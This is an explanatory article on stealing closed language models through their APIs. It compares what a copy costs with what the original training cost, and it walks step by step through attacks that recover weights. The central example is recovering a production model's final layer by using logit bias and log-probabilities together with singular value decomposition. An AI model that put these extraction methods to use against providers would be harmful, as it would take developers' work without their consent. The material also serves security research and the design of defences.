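# Stealing closed language models through their APIs: what a copy costs and how much shared early layers save

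## What a closed model is and what counts as a copy

A closed language model is one that outsiders can query but cannot download. Its owner runs it on its own servers and offers access through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text and get text back. The owner keeps the weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine every output. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Of these, 45 were released through an API, more than by any other route. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many weights several of their largest models have.

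Training such a model is expensive. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware and energy for the final training run cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research institute Epoch AI up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Yet RAND's short reference entry *Model Extraction* says that someone who collects thousands of questions and answers from such a model can train a copycat "at a fraction of the original cost". How can asking questions be enough to partly duplicate a model that was so expensive to train?

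Model extraction, or model stealing, means using a model's answers to build a full or partial copy without access to its files. One way is to work out the weights: the model computes every answer from them, so enough answers narrow down what they can be. The other is to use the answers as training examples for a second model, whose builder benefits from the first model's training and pays only for the queries. The quality of the copy is a separate question. RAND gives no number for its "fraction", and Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, judge that models trained on another model's answers "typically significantly underperform the teacher". RAND's claim and theirs can both be true, because people use "copy" for several different things, and the cheap copies are those that match the original only loosely.

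### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The length of each vector is fixed and is called the hidden dimension. In the simplest kind of network, a layer multiplies the incoming vector a by a table of weights A, adds further weights b, and applies a fixed function g to each entry of the result. The layer's output is therefore g(Aa + b), and each entry of it is the output of one neuron. A common choice for g is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain blocks much like this one and an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens in the text.

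The early layers are those nearest the input. They process the text first, and every later layer works on what they pass along. At the far end, the final layer multiplies the vector by one more table of weights and produces a logit, a raw score, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again to pick the next one.

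Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as example answers written by people, to make it useful for particular tasks. A developer can fine-tune all the layers or freeze some, keeping their weights fixed while the others change. Many base models are public, so a company can build a closed product on weights that anyone can download.

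### What an outsider sees

Every API returns text, and some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the pᵢ above, for some of the candidate tokens. Text shows an extractor only which token the system picked. A complete list of log-probabilities gives the logits up to one shared constant, because log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and the subtracted term is the same for every token.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank a classifier's possible replies from least to most revealing: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. They generally expect extraction to work better the more the replies reveal.

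What an outsider already knows about the model also matters. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls access black-box when the outsider can send queries and knows little or nothing else, and white-box when the outsider knows the system fully. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers) but not its weights. The grey-box case that affects cost most is a closed model whose developer started from a public base model, which Jagielski and colleagues list among the things an extractor may know. An extractor who knows the base model may have some of the closed model's weights before sending any queries, at least if the developer left the early layers frozen.

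### Same weights, same outputs, same scores

The strictest kind of copy has the same architecture and the same weights as the original. Jagielski and colleagues call its production exact extraction.

A looser kind of copy matches the original's outputs, either completely or to some degree. A copy is functionally equivalent if its output equals the original's on every possible input. Fidelity is the share of inputs from a chosen source, such as photographs or customer questions, on which the two models' outputs agree. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs the researchers chose. Functional equivalence means 100% fidelity on any set of inputs.

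The loosest kind of copy only has to perform as well as the original on some task. Accuracy measures how often the copy gives the correct answer, regardless of what the original outputs. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as the fraction of N test inputs where f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and fidelity as the fraction where f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ). Here f is the original, f̂ is the copy and yᵢ is the correct answer.

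A student (a model trained on another's outputs) that scores as well as its teacher on one benchmark but fails elsewhere is a copy only in the sense of accuracy on that benchmark. Even there, its answers may differ from the teacher's, since two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on a fifth of the questions. To measure how agreement falls on unfamiliar inputs, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a small classifier of clothing pictures on the same set of its answers, varying only the randomness of training. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures doctored to mislead the classifier, and 60.2% of random noise. Where two copies disagree, at least one must differ from the original. Even with the random seeds fixed, agreement on the test pictures was only 93.7%, because of small variations in how the graphics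 chips carried out the arithmetic.

A student that repeats its teacher's mistakes has higher fidelity but may be a worse model. If the teacher errs on 10% of inputs, a student with perfect fidelity is 90% accurate. Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service would prefer a student that corrects those errors, but someone who wants to search the copy for the original's weaknesses needs a student that reproduces them.

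Shared mistakes are also stronger evidence of copying than shared successes, since two competent models will agree on most right answers even when neither is a copy of the other. The same paper compares a classifier that Facebook trained on a billion Instagram pictures with a network trained on the public labels of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Counting the top five guesses, the two agreed 95.11% of the time, although the network had never seen an answer from the classifier. Training on the classifier's answers instead raised agreement to 96.24%, a gain of only 1.13 percentage points over using no queries.

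Exchanging two neurons in one layer, together with the weights into and out of them, changes a network's weight tables but not its function. The next layer receives the same numbers in a different order, multiplies them by weights in the matching order, and gets the same sum. A layer of ten neurons allows 3,628,800 orderings. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it also leaves the function unchanged. For example, 3·ReLU(2x) and 1.5·ReLU(4x) are the same function of x.

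No set of queries can distinguish between such networks, which is why Jagielski and colleagues treat exact extraction as unattainable. Queries can at most yield one of the networks that behave identically, and claims to have "recovered the weights" normally mean recovery up to these rearrangements. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes small extracted networks, some of which matched their originals to within 2⁻⁴⁵, about three parts in a hundred trillion, in a check over a billion inputs, even though the procedure for lining up the two sets of weights failed. (A failed match does not prove that no match exists.) These rearrangements also matter to anyone who hopes to reuse layers, because a reordered layer works inside its own network but, if spliced into the original, would feed every later layer the right numbers in the wrong places.

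Functional equivalence is a demanding standard even with this allowance. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, at most one in pᵏ, where p is the number of values each input can take and k grows with the width of the network. Finding one of those inputs can take on the order of pᵏ queries, or about 10²⁴ for an ordinary picture with 256 brightness levels and k = 10. They also prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases, even when both sets of weights are known. NIST summarises this as a proof that extraction itself is NP-hard, but the theorem is about deciding equivalence. These are also worst cases built for the purpose, and a network trained for a real task may well be easier to copy.

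### Theft, distillation and published weights

Stealing the weight file differs from extraction, which requires no break-in and uses only the model's answers. Brown and colleagues study an intruder who has already broken into the server and needs to smuggle the weights out over the network. That intruder gets the strictest kind of copy, down to the order of the neurons, and needs training only to repair the model if the file was compressed too heavily.

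Distillation is harder to distinguish from extraction, because both train a student on a teacher's outputs. Laboratories distill their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that ordinary distillation usually assumes full access to the teacher and its original training data, so the student can learn from internal vectors as well as outputs. A distillation method also works for extraction when the student needs only the teacher's responses and learns after the teacher's training has ended. The two then differ in permission and in how much information is available. Downloading published weights is neither theft nor extraction, since the owner has released them, though a licence may limit their use.

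*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "extraction" more broadly, to include recovering training texts and hidden prompts, though neither of these produces a model.

### From simple classifiers to language models

The first targets were far simpler than language models. Lowd and Meek showed how to recover a linear classifier from its labels alone, and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) later attacked models on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their simplest case was logistic regression, which returns a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)) for an input x of d numbers. Each answer can be rearranged into a linear equation, w·x + β = log(p/(1 − p)), so d + 1 queries are very likely to be enough to solve for the d + 1 unknown parameters. On Amazon's service they needed 650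 queries for one model and 1,485 for another. On BigML's, they copied two decision trees by searching through the branches, which took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, although the originals were stand-ins that the researchers had trained in their own accounts. When a service withheld its confidence values, the attack could take up to 100 times as many queries. Language models followed within a few years. Zhao and colleagues credit Krishna and colleagues with showing that query access alone was enough to train working imitations of services built on BERT, an early language model from Google. Direct recovery of weights has made much less progress. Its best-known result is the recovery of a production model's final layer, and Zhao and colleagues call complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

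## What duplicating a model costs, term by term

Training a language model and copying one from its answers both consist mostly of multiplying vectors by tables of weights, so we can measure the computation for both in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

When a model processes a token, it multiplies nearly every weight by a number and adds the product to a sum. That makes two operations per weight, or about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N weights. This is the forward pass, and answering a query takes nothing more. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to improve the prediction. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one: every layer needs one set of gradients (rates at which the error changes) for its weights and another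 for its inputs. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token, and training on D tokens takes

C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and deliberately left out two things. One is the part of attention that compares each token with the others, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. For a text of S tokens and a model with L layers and hidden dimension d, it adds about 6SdL FLOP per training token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, 126 layers and a hidden dimension of 16,384. Meta trained it mostly on stretches of 8,192 tokens, for which the extra term is 4% of 6N. For stretches of 128,000 tokens, it would be about two thirds of 6N.

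The other omission is the table that turns tokens into vectors. In Llama 3.1 405B, this table holds 128,000 × 16,384 numbers, or about 0.5% of the model's weights. In the 8-billion-weight version it holds over 6%, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring such tables can bias estimates for small models. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their weights. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, sets N to the number of weights active for each token.

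### The two bills

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³ ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Anyone can download this model, so nobody needs to extract it, but it is a good example because Meta disclosed both N and D.

The bill for a copy has three parts: a base model to start from, the queries, and the training of the student. Suppose that the teacher has N weights, the student has n, and the student trains once on T tokens of the teacher's answers. The arithmetic is then

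base model + 2NT + 6nT

The provider's computers perform the 2NT computation, which the extractor pays for through the API price. With a free base model and a student as large as the teacher, the total is 8NT. For an assumed 10 billion tokens from a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is 8 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.2×10²² FLOP, or 0.09% of the original training compute. The formula doesn't predict how good the student will be.

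With a smaller student, the provider does most of the computation. If the student has 8 billion weights, training it on the same 10 billion tokens takes 4.8×10²⁰ FLOP, while producing the answers takes 8.1×10²¹, about 17 times as much. Each additional pass through the answers adds 6nT FLOP but requires no new queries. Long prompts add to the provider's computation because the teacher uses about 2N FLOP on every token it reads or writes.

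How many tokens can the student use before copying becomes the more expensive route? Take a student of the teacher's size that starts from random weights. Copying costs 8NT and the original training cost 6ND, so the two are equal when

T = ¾D

A student the same size as its teacher takes more compute than the original did if it trains on more than three quarters of the original token count. For Llama 3.1 405B, that limit is 11.7 trillion tokens. Training the student takes as much compute per token as training the original did, and generating the teacher's answers adds a third, so copying can save compute only if the student learns from fewer tokens. For a student of another size, the break-even token count is T = 3D/(1 + 3n/N). A student a tenth of the teacher's size could use 2.3 times the original token count, though it would probably be a weaker model. However small the student, the limit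 stays below 3D, because at 3D tokens the queries alone would take as much compute as the original training run.

### The same bills in dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money by dividing by the speed the chips actually reach, which gives chip-hours, and multiplying by the rental price. Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, each running at about 400 trillion FLOP per second, roughly 40% of its maximum. At that speed, 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP takes 26 million chip-hours, or about 69 days on 16,000 chips. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which puts the run at $40 million to $79 million, or $53 million at a middle price of $2. Meta used its own machines, so this is what the run would have cost to rent.

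Training the same-sized student on 10 billion tokens would take 17,000 chip-hours, or $34,000 at the middle price. An extractor would probably run the chips less efficiently than Meta. At $3 per chip-hour and 15% of maximum speed, the low end of Denain and Wu's range for pre-training, the cost rises to about $137,000.

The answers cost extra. API prices differ between models and change often, but at a round $10 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens cost $100,000. That brings the whole copy to about $134,000, or 0.25% of the cost of the original run. Buying 15.6 trillion tokens would cost $156 million, about three times as much as the original run, not counting the cost of training the student.

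The break-even point therefore comes sooner in dollars than in FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, training a model of this size costs about $3.40 per million tokens. Buying the answers adds $10 per million, so the student's builder pays $13.40 per million and reaches the cost of the original run after 3.9 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the original number. If the original run used D tokens, training costs c per token and the API price is p per token, the break-even point is T = D·c/(c + p) tokens.

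By the FLOP rule, generating an answer should cost a third as much as training on it, or about $1.10 per million tokens at these rates. The assumed $10 is higher because chips run less efficiently when answering queries than when training, and because providers charge a margin. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, leaving about 85 cents of every dollar after those costs.

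### Why 10 billion tokens could be enough

Ten billion tokens is very little text for a model with 405 billion weights, about one token for every 40 weights. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper, is the best-known guide to how much text a model needs. It draws on over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It concludes that developers with more computation available should increase the model's size and the amount of text in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised putting most of any increase into size. To test the new rule, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights, but four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

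The rule follows from a formula fitted to such experiments. It describes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. With a fixed budget C = 6ND, a larger model must train on less text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero shows that the error is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The measured values of α and β are nearly equal, and if they are exactly equal, D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that with α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85A, the ratio is about 20 tokens per weight. A model trained at the best ratio for its budget is called compute-optimal.

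Meta's experiments on its own data gave a higher ratio than 20 tokens per weight. Meta concluded that the best use of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP was to train a model of 402 billion weights on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per weight. It also found that with large compute budgets, moving somewhat away from the optimum does little harm. By either ratio, 10 billion tokens is too little text to train a large student from random weights. At 20 tokens per weight, it is enough for a model of 500 million weights.

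Most published models train on far more text than the rule suggests. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected token and weight counts for 257 base models. Excluding mixture-of-experts models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per weight for models with fewer than 1 billion weights, 1,040 for those with 1 billion to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 billion to 100 billion. Developers overtrain on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they want a small model that is cheap to run, and each token the model later processes takes 2N FLOP however long the training lasted.

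Overtraining the teacher also makes a copy look less compute-intensive, because it raises the training compute that the copy is compared with. Copying the teacher into a student of the same size takes 8NT/(6ND) = 4T/(3D) of the original training compute. For a given number of teacher tokens T, this share depends on how much text the teacher was trained on (D), not on its size (N). The table applies the formula to three models, with T set to 10 billion tokens. The first is compute-optimal by the Chinchilla rule, and the last, from Alibaba, is heavily overtrained.

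| Teacher | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Training, FLOP | Same-sized student, FLOP | Share | Break-even from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9×10²³ | 5.6×10²¹ | 0.95% | 1.05 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8×10²⁵ | 3.2×10²² | 0.09% | 11.7 trillion tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7×10²⁴ | 6.4×10²⁰ | 0.04% | 27 trillion tokens |

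An exact copy follows a similar pattern because the amount of information in the weights grows with N, not with the length of training.

The small shares in the table assume a student that can already write and has learned much of what its training text contains, such as a public base model. *UberWeb* puts the training of Qwen3-8B at 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP. An extractor who downloads its base version and trains it on 10 billion tokens of answers adds 4.8×10²⁰ FLOP, so Alibaba's training used 3,600 times as much compute as the extractor's. Freezing some layers would reduce the extractor's compute further.

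To copy a closed model of 405 billion weights, an extractor could start from Llama 3.1 405B and use 3.2×10²² FLOP, but Meta had already used 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train Llama. If the closed model took as much computation to train, the two models together took twice the computation of one. Any number of people can use the same download, so each user's share of Meta's computation may be tiny. But an extractor who finds no public base model of the right size and quality has to pre-train one, and the break-even calculation then applies again.

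### What the final run leaves out

The $53 million covers only the run that produced the finished weights. Before that run, developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts, data and staff. Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024. It started from press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running its products, and $1 billion a year for research that OpenAI was writing off over several years. Epoch assumed that "several" meant two, which brings research to $2 billion and total R&D to $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million.

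The estimate is rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. OpenAI's figures dated from September 2024 and included a forecast for the rest of the year.

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch, later made the same comparison for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending on R&D computing when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the final runs for that family of models, the share would be 12.2%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research on those models. These are all shares of spending, and experiments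 tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual arithmetic.

Spending has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI put OpenAI's R&D computing at a projected $9 billion for 2025. OpenAI's audited R&D costs for that year were about $19 billion, a category that normally includes salaries as well as computing, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's computing spending for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use of its models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter alone at nearly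 $10 billion. None of these later figures separates out the final runs, so the one-tenth share for OpenAI applies only to 2024.

Counting all R&D computing as the developer's cost makes copying look about ten times cheaper still. If the training run for Llama 3.1 405B also made up a tenth of its developer's R&D computing cost, the $134,000 copy would cost about 0.025% of that total. This somewhat understates the relative cost of copying, because part of any year's research goes into models that are released later or never.

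Staff cost less than computing at the two companies that report both. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax spent 15% of its total expenses on staff and 45% on R&D computing in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent 23% and 59% in the first half of that year.

### What the extractor avoids

An extractor who starts from a public base model skips the final training run, the experiments that shaped it and the preparation of the data. Meta did all this work for models whose weights anyone can download. It trained trial models with 40 million to 16 billion weights to choose the size of its largest model, and trained others to decide how much mathematics, code and foreign-language text to include in the data. It also removed duplicates from the text it had gathered from the web, and built classifiers to pick out the better pages.

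After pre-training, Meta trained its models in several rounds on example answers and human preferences. A student trained on the finished model's answers gets some of the benefit of those rounds without anyone having to collect the preferences again. Meta itself saved effort this way when it used its largest model to improve the smaller ones.

Failures also cost the extractor less. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty graphics chips alone, and its engineers had to build a system to recover from them. An extractor who trained a same-sized student 100 times on the same purchased answers would spend $3.4 million at the rates given earlier, about 6% of the cost of the original run.

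The extractor still has to choose the questions, throw out bad answers, test the student and pay people to do all this. Running the student also costs money. If it is as large as the teacher, it needs the same 2N FLOP per token. A model has used as much computation in service as in training once it has processed 3D tokens, or 47 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B.

It is harder to tell how much companies that follow the leaders save on experiments. Denain and Wu reason that such a company can learn what works from publications, rumours or the answers of other companies' models, so it should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its R&D computing into final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of distilling its models on a large scale, fits that prediction. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's and does not clearly fit. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only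 three companies, with wide margins of error on each.

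## Recovering the weights themselves, and why it stops at the last layer

Published attacks on commercial language models have recovered weights only from the final layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in API fees. Their method needs little more than linear algebra, and it fails on the rest of the model because those layers are not linear.

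The final layer is a table W with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the hidden vector. If g(p) is the vector that the other layers compute from a prompt p, the logits are

z = W · g(p)

Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, computes 32,000 logits from a vector of 8,192 numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently. The way they vary together reveals most of the information in W.

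### Five logits from two numbers

Take a model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 2). Three prompts might give these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

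An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third list is the second minus the first. Every later list will also be a weighted sum of the first two. Lists of five unrelated numbers would almost never fit this pattern, so the outsider can conclude that the hidden dimension is 2.

In every list, C's logit is A's plus B's, D's is twice A's minus B's, and E's is A's plus twice B's, so the rows of W must be related in the same way. But the outsider cannot work out the rows for A and B from the lists. The outsider could use the first two lists as the columns of a table, which gives the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (5, 5). This table equals WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). A model with the final layer WG and the hidden vectors G⁻¹g(p) would produce exactly the same logits, so the outsider cannot determine G. W has ten entries and G has four, so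 the logits determine six numbers.

With a real model, rounding errors spoil the exact sums. Carlini and colleagues therefore collect the logits for more than h prompts, where h is the hidden dimension, and apply singular value decomposition. This standard procedure finds the directions in which the lists of logits vary and gives each a singular value, which measures how much they vary in that direction. Exactly h singular values would be above zero if rounding didn't make the others tiny instead of zero. In descending order, h is therefore the number of singular values before the largest drop. The same decomposition yields WG for some unknown h × h matrix G.

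The team first tested the method on six open models of known size. For five of them, it gave the hidden dimension to within one. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because at the model's usual precision the final hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions. With the best choice of G, the typical error in the recovered weights was between 3×10⁻⁵ and 6×10⁻⁴, compared with 2×10⁻² for the weights of a randomly initialised model. Storing a 7-billion-weight LLaMA at 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16 made no meaningful difference to the recovery of h.

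Carlini and colleagues also prove that no set of queries can determine G completely, because a transformer's other layers can compensate for some changes to W. Most transformers rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the final layer, which limits these changes to rotations and reflections. In principle, that lets an extractor work out about half of the h² unknown numbers in G. The researchers' procedure for this worked on a model with 14 million weights, but they consider it too slow for large production models.

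### What the final layer cost

No commercial API that the team knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to make the model favour or avoid certain words. A large bias pushes an unlikely token into the top five, so the API returns its log-probability, and the extractor then subtracts the bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every logit for a prompt, up to a shared constant.

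OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

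The team did not extract the last three matrices, to keep the weights secure, and withheld the two GPT-3.5 sizes at OpenAI's request.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish a figure for GPT-3.5. They collected nearly 6,000 complete lists from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of under $1,000, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only make the number look larger. The drop is good evidence for an upper limit of about 4,650, but the evidence for 4,096 is weaker because developers don't always choose powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, and two of the four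 original LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656.

Finlayson and colleagues point out that most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around 7 billion weights, which suggests that GPT-3.5 is roughly that size, unless it is a mixture-of-experts model with many more. A customer could also use the set of logit lists that a model can produce as a fingerprint, to check whether the provider has quietly changed the model. Knowing that set also reduces the number of calls needed for each later list. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, a complete list takes about 800 calls instead of 20,000 or more, which would help someone who wants to train a student on complete lists. But Finlayson and colleagues see no way for a competitor to use the hidden dimension to improve its own model, and Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last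 layer.

Before either attack became public, Google and OpenAI restricted the combined use of biases and log-probabilities that had made the weights cheap to recover. In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini's team describes notifying the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never let customers set biases, so its models were not vulnerable. The restriction makes the attack more expensive, but it is still possible in theory. The team's best method without log-probabilities needs 3.7 queries for each logit, about 15 times as many as the original attack.

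### A small part of the model

For LLaMA 65B, W contains 32,000 × 8,192 numbers, or about 262 million weights, which is 0.4% of the model. Even this 0.4% is incomplete, because the matrix G, with 67 million numbers, is unknown. W takes up a larger share of small models with large vocabularies, but the extractor always lacks the layers that turn a prompt into g(p).

The extractor can't remove the final layer and repeat the procedure on the one before, because the procedure counts directions and a nonlinear function can create new ones. Suppose that a layer receives a single number x. If it outputs (3x, 2x), every output lies on one line, and counting directions correctly gives 1. If it outputs (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), then x = 1 gives (1, 0) and x = −1 gives (0, 1), so the count is 2 although the layer still received only one number. Adding ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) as outputs brings the count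 to 4. The extractor can therefore no longer infer the number of inputs from the count, and the outputs no longer have a simple link to the weights.

Transformers pose two more obstacles. Each layer passes on a vector of the same length h, so there is no narrow point like the one just before the logits. Each layer also adds its output to the vector it received, so the final hidden vector is a rescaled sum of contributions from all the layers. The extractor sees only this sum, and only up to G.

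Carlini and colleagues write that they see no obvious way to extend the attack past the final layer. One defense they suggest is to expand the hidden vector to more entries than there are tokens, with a nonlinear function, before converting it to logits. This would stop the attack, but for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the conversion to logits alone would need more than 10 billion weights.

### Why the attacks on small networks do not carry over

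Researchers have recovered several layers of much smaller networks, and nonlinear functions were what made it possible. The output of a ReLU network is made up of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and a kink appears wherever a neuron switches on or off. Take a network with one neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4)

With x₂ held at 0, the output stays at zero until x₁ reaches 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. With x₁ held at 0, it stays at zero until x₂ reaches 4 and then rises with a slope of 3. The neuron's weights are in the same 2 to 1 ratio as the slopes, and the positions of the kinks give the threshold. The overall scale remains unknown, but this doesn't matter because another weight can compensate for it.

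In a larger network, the extractor looks for the kinks that belong to the first layer, solves for that layer's weights, calculates its output, and moves on to the next layer. The slope changes by the same amount whether a neuron is switching on or off, so the extractor needs a separate search to find the signs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* compares this attack to breaking a cipher by choosing the messages to encrypt, with the weights as the secret key. Unlike ciphers, which are designed to withstand this kind of attack, neural networks are trained to be accurate.

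To find a kink, an extractor needs to change the input by tiny amounts, but a language-model API accepts tokens, and there is no input partway between "cat" and "dog". The extractor also needs very precise outputs to measure how a slope changes. The published attacks usually assume 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, while language models commonly use 16-bit numbers, which have about three. Carlini and colleagues add that language models are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted this way, mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, and contain attention and other parts that these attacks cannot handle.

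Work from 2025 and 2026 removes some of these limits one at a time. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that also learn the slope for negative inputs during training. Other papers, many of them cited in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), cover image networks, other nonlinear functions and targets that return only a label. But depth and precision remain problems. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues gave their attack privileged access to the target's gradients, hidden values and parameters, but it still recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial ReLU network. It recovered between 51 and 57 with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

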